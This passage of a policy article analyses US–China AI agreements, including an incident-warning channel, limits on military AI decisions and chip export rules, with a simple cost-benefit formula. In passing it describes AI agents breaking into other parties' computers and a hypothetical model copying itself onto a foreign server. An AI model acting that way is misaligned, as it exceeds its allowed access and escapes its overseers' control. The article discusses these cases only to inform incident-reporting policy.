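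Some people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 agreement on that hotline specified the cable's route, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end. The AI channel needs less equipment but much better definitions. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but a company may need weeks to work out whether its agents have broken into somebody else's computers, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own cases.

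An official on duty therefore needs to know what to report while the facts are still uncertain. For example, an American company might find that copies of its model have been running on a rented server in Singapore for two days, without knowing whether the model copied itself or a thief put it there. A useful agreement would specify whether Washington has to tell Beijing at once, wait for an investigation, or say nothing unless Chinese computers are affected. It would also have to protect the information, since a warning that included exactly how a model escaped could help someone else attack the same company.

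### What happened at the same time?

Neither government slowed the competition while it negotiated. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced the rule that restricts Chinese use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Bessent said on his return that "remote access has been curtailed" and that the H200, an older Nvidia chip, was still the best China could buy under licence. Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China wants to build its own chips.

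He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He thought this competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions. That is plausible, because the agreement leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like. But competition would affect an agreement to slow down, because a slowdown could affect a country's lead.

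### How each side reads the record

The Trump administration presents the agreements as proof that it can manage the risks without giving up the race. Bessent describes the economic relationship as one to "de-risk", not decouple, and he takes much the same approach to AI. Supporters of racing can accept all the agreements, because none prevents an American company from training a more powerful model. They can also point out that Xi talks about human control without saying what China would stop doing.

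Supporters of cooperation see the start of broader cooperation. Analysts told CBS News and the Associated Press that the September summit mattered less for any breakthrough than for setting up groups that could keep disputes from getting worse. Earlier that month, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had similarly written that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition, and called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

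Abiri wants the dialogue to cover next what developers must do before they release a system. This would go much further than having the governments warn each other after an accident, since it would affect how companies build their products. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is a start, but a government can learn how its rival tests models without requiring its own companies to test theirs the same way.

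The Yuyuan Tantian post is also more hopeful than it would have been a few months earlier, according to its author. It quotes Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator, who thinks federal cooperation may be slow and California could go first. Most of the leading American developers are in California, so its rules matter. But a state cannot make a treaty with China, and Trump has been trying to override state AI laws.

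Most of the American reaction to the three-way summit in Shenzhen was about issues other than AI. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, called it "a historic embarrassment" because Putin was there. A binding AI agreement would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and a summit that Democrats regard as a gift to Putin is a poor starting point for winning them.

### Do small agreements make a large one more likely?

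The United States and China have agreed on AI issues at least twice. Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even though Trump wants to win the AI race, he agreed with Xi on a channel for AI incidents, which both governments have confirmed.

But few serious supporters of racing make such a sweeping claim. They more often argue that China won't accept a limit that requires it to give up something it wants, or won't comply with one. The record provides very little evidence about that, because neither country has given up anything it wanted.

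A simple formula shows why the two kinds of agreement are so different. A government gains by signing if

*B* > *C* + *qL*

where *B* is the benefit of the agreement, *C* is the cost of keeping its own promise, *q* is the chance that the other side cheats without detection, and *L* is the loss if that happens.

For a warning channel, *C* and *L* are close to zero, so even a small benefit is enough to justify signing, however little the two sides trust each other. For a halt to AI development, suppose that *C* is 20, *L* is 100, and the chance of undetected cheating is 30%. The halt is then worth signing only if its benefit is above 50. If better verification cut the chance of undetected cheating to 5%, the benefit would only have to be above 25. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a government could sensibly sign every agreement in the table and still refuse a halt.

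Small agreements could also make a large one easier. If officials agree on what counts as a serious loss of control, they can use that definition in a later treaty. Reports of incidents might convince both governments that the danger is real, which would raise *B*. Joint work on testing might lower *q*. None of this is certain. Washington and Moscow signed their hotline agreement in June 1963 and a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August, but they had been negotiating over the tests since 1958, so the hotline probably did little to bring about the treaty.

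The agreement on military decisions is the most likely to provide better evidence soon. If China confirmed Bessent's broad version in writing, both armies would have accepted a real restriction on weapons they want. This would not limit AGI development, but it would be the first US–China agreement on AI that required the two sides to give up something substantial.

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires in January, and neither government appears to have announced a new AI agreement for the meeting. A one-page joint text that defined what counts as an incident and named an office in each capital would strengthen the warning channel more than another statement about human control.
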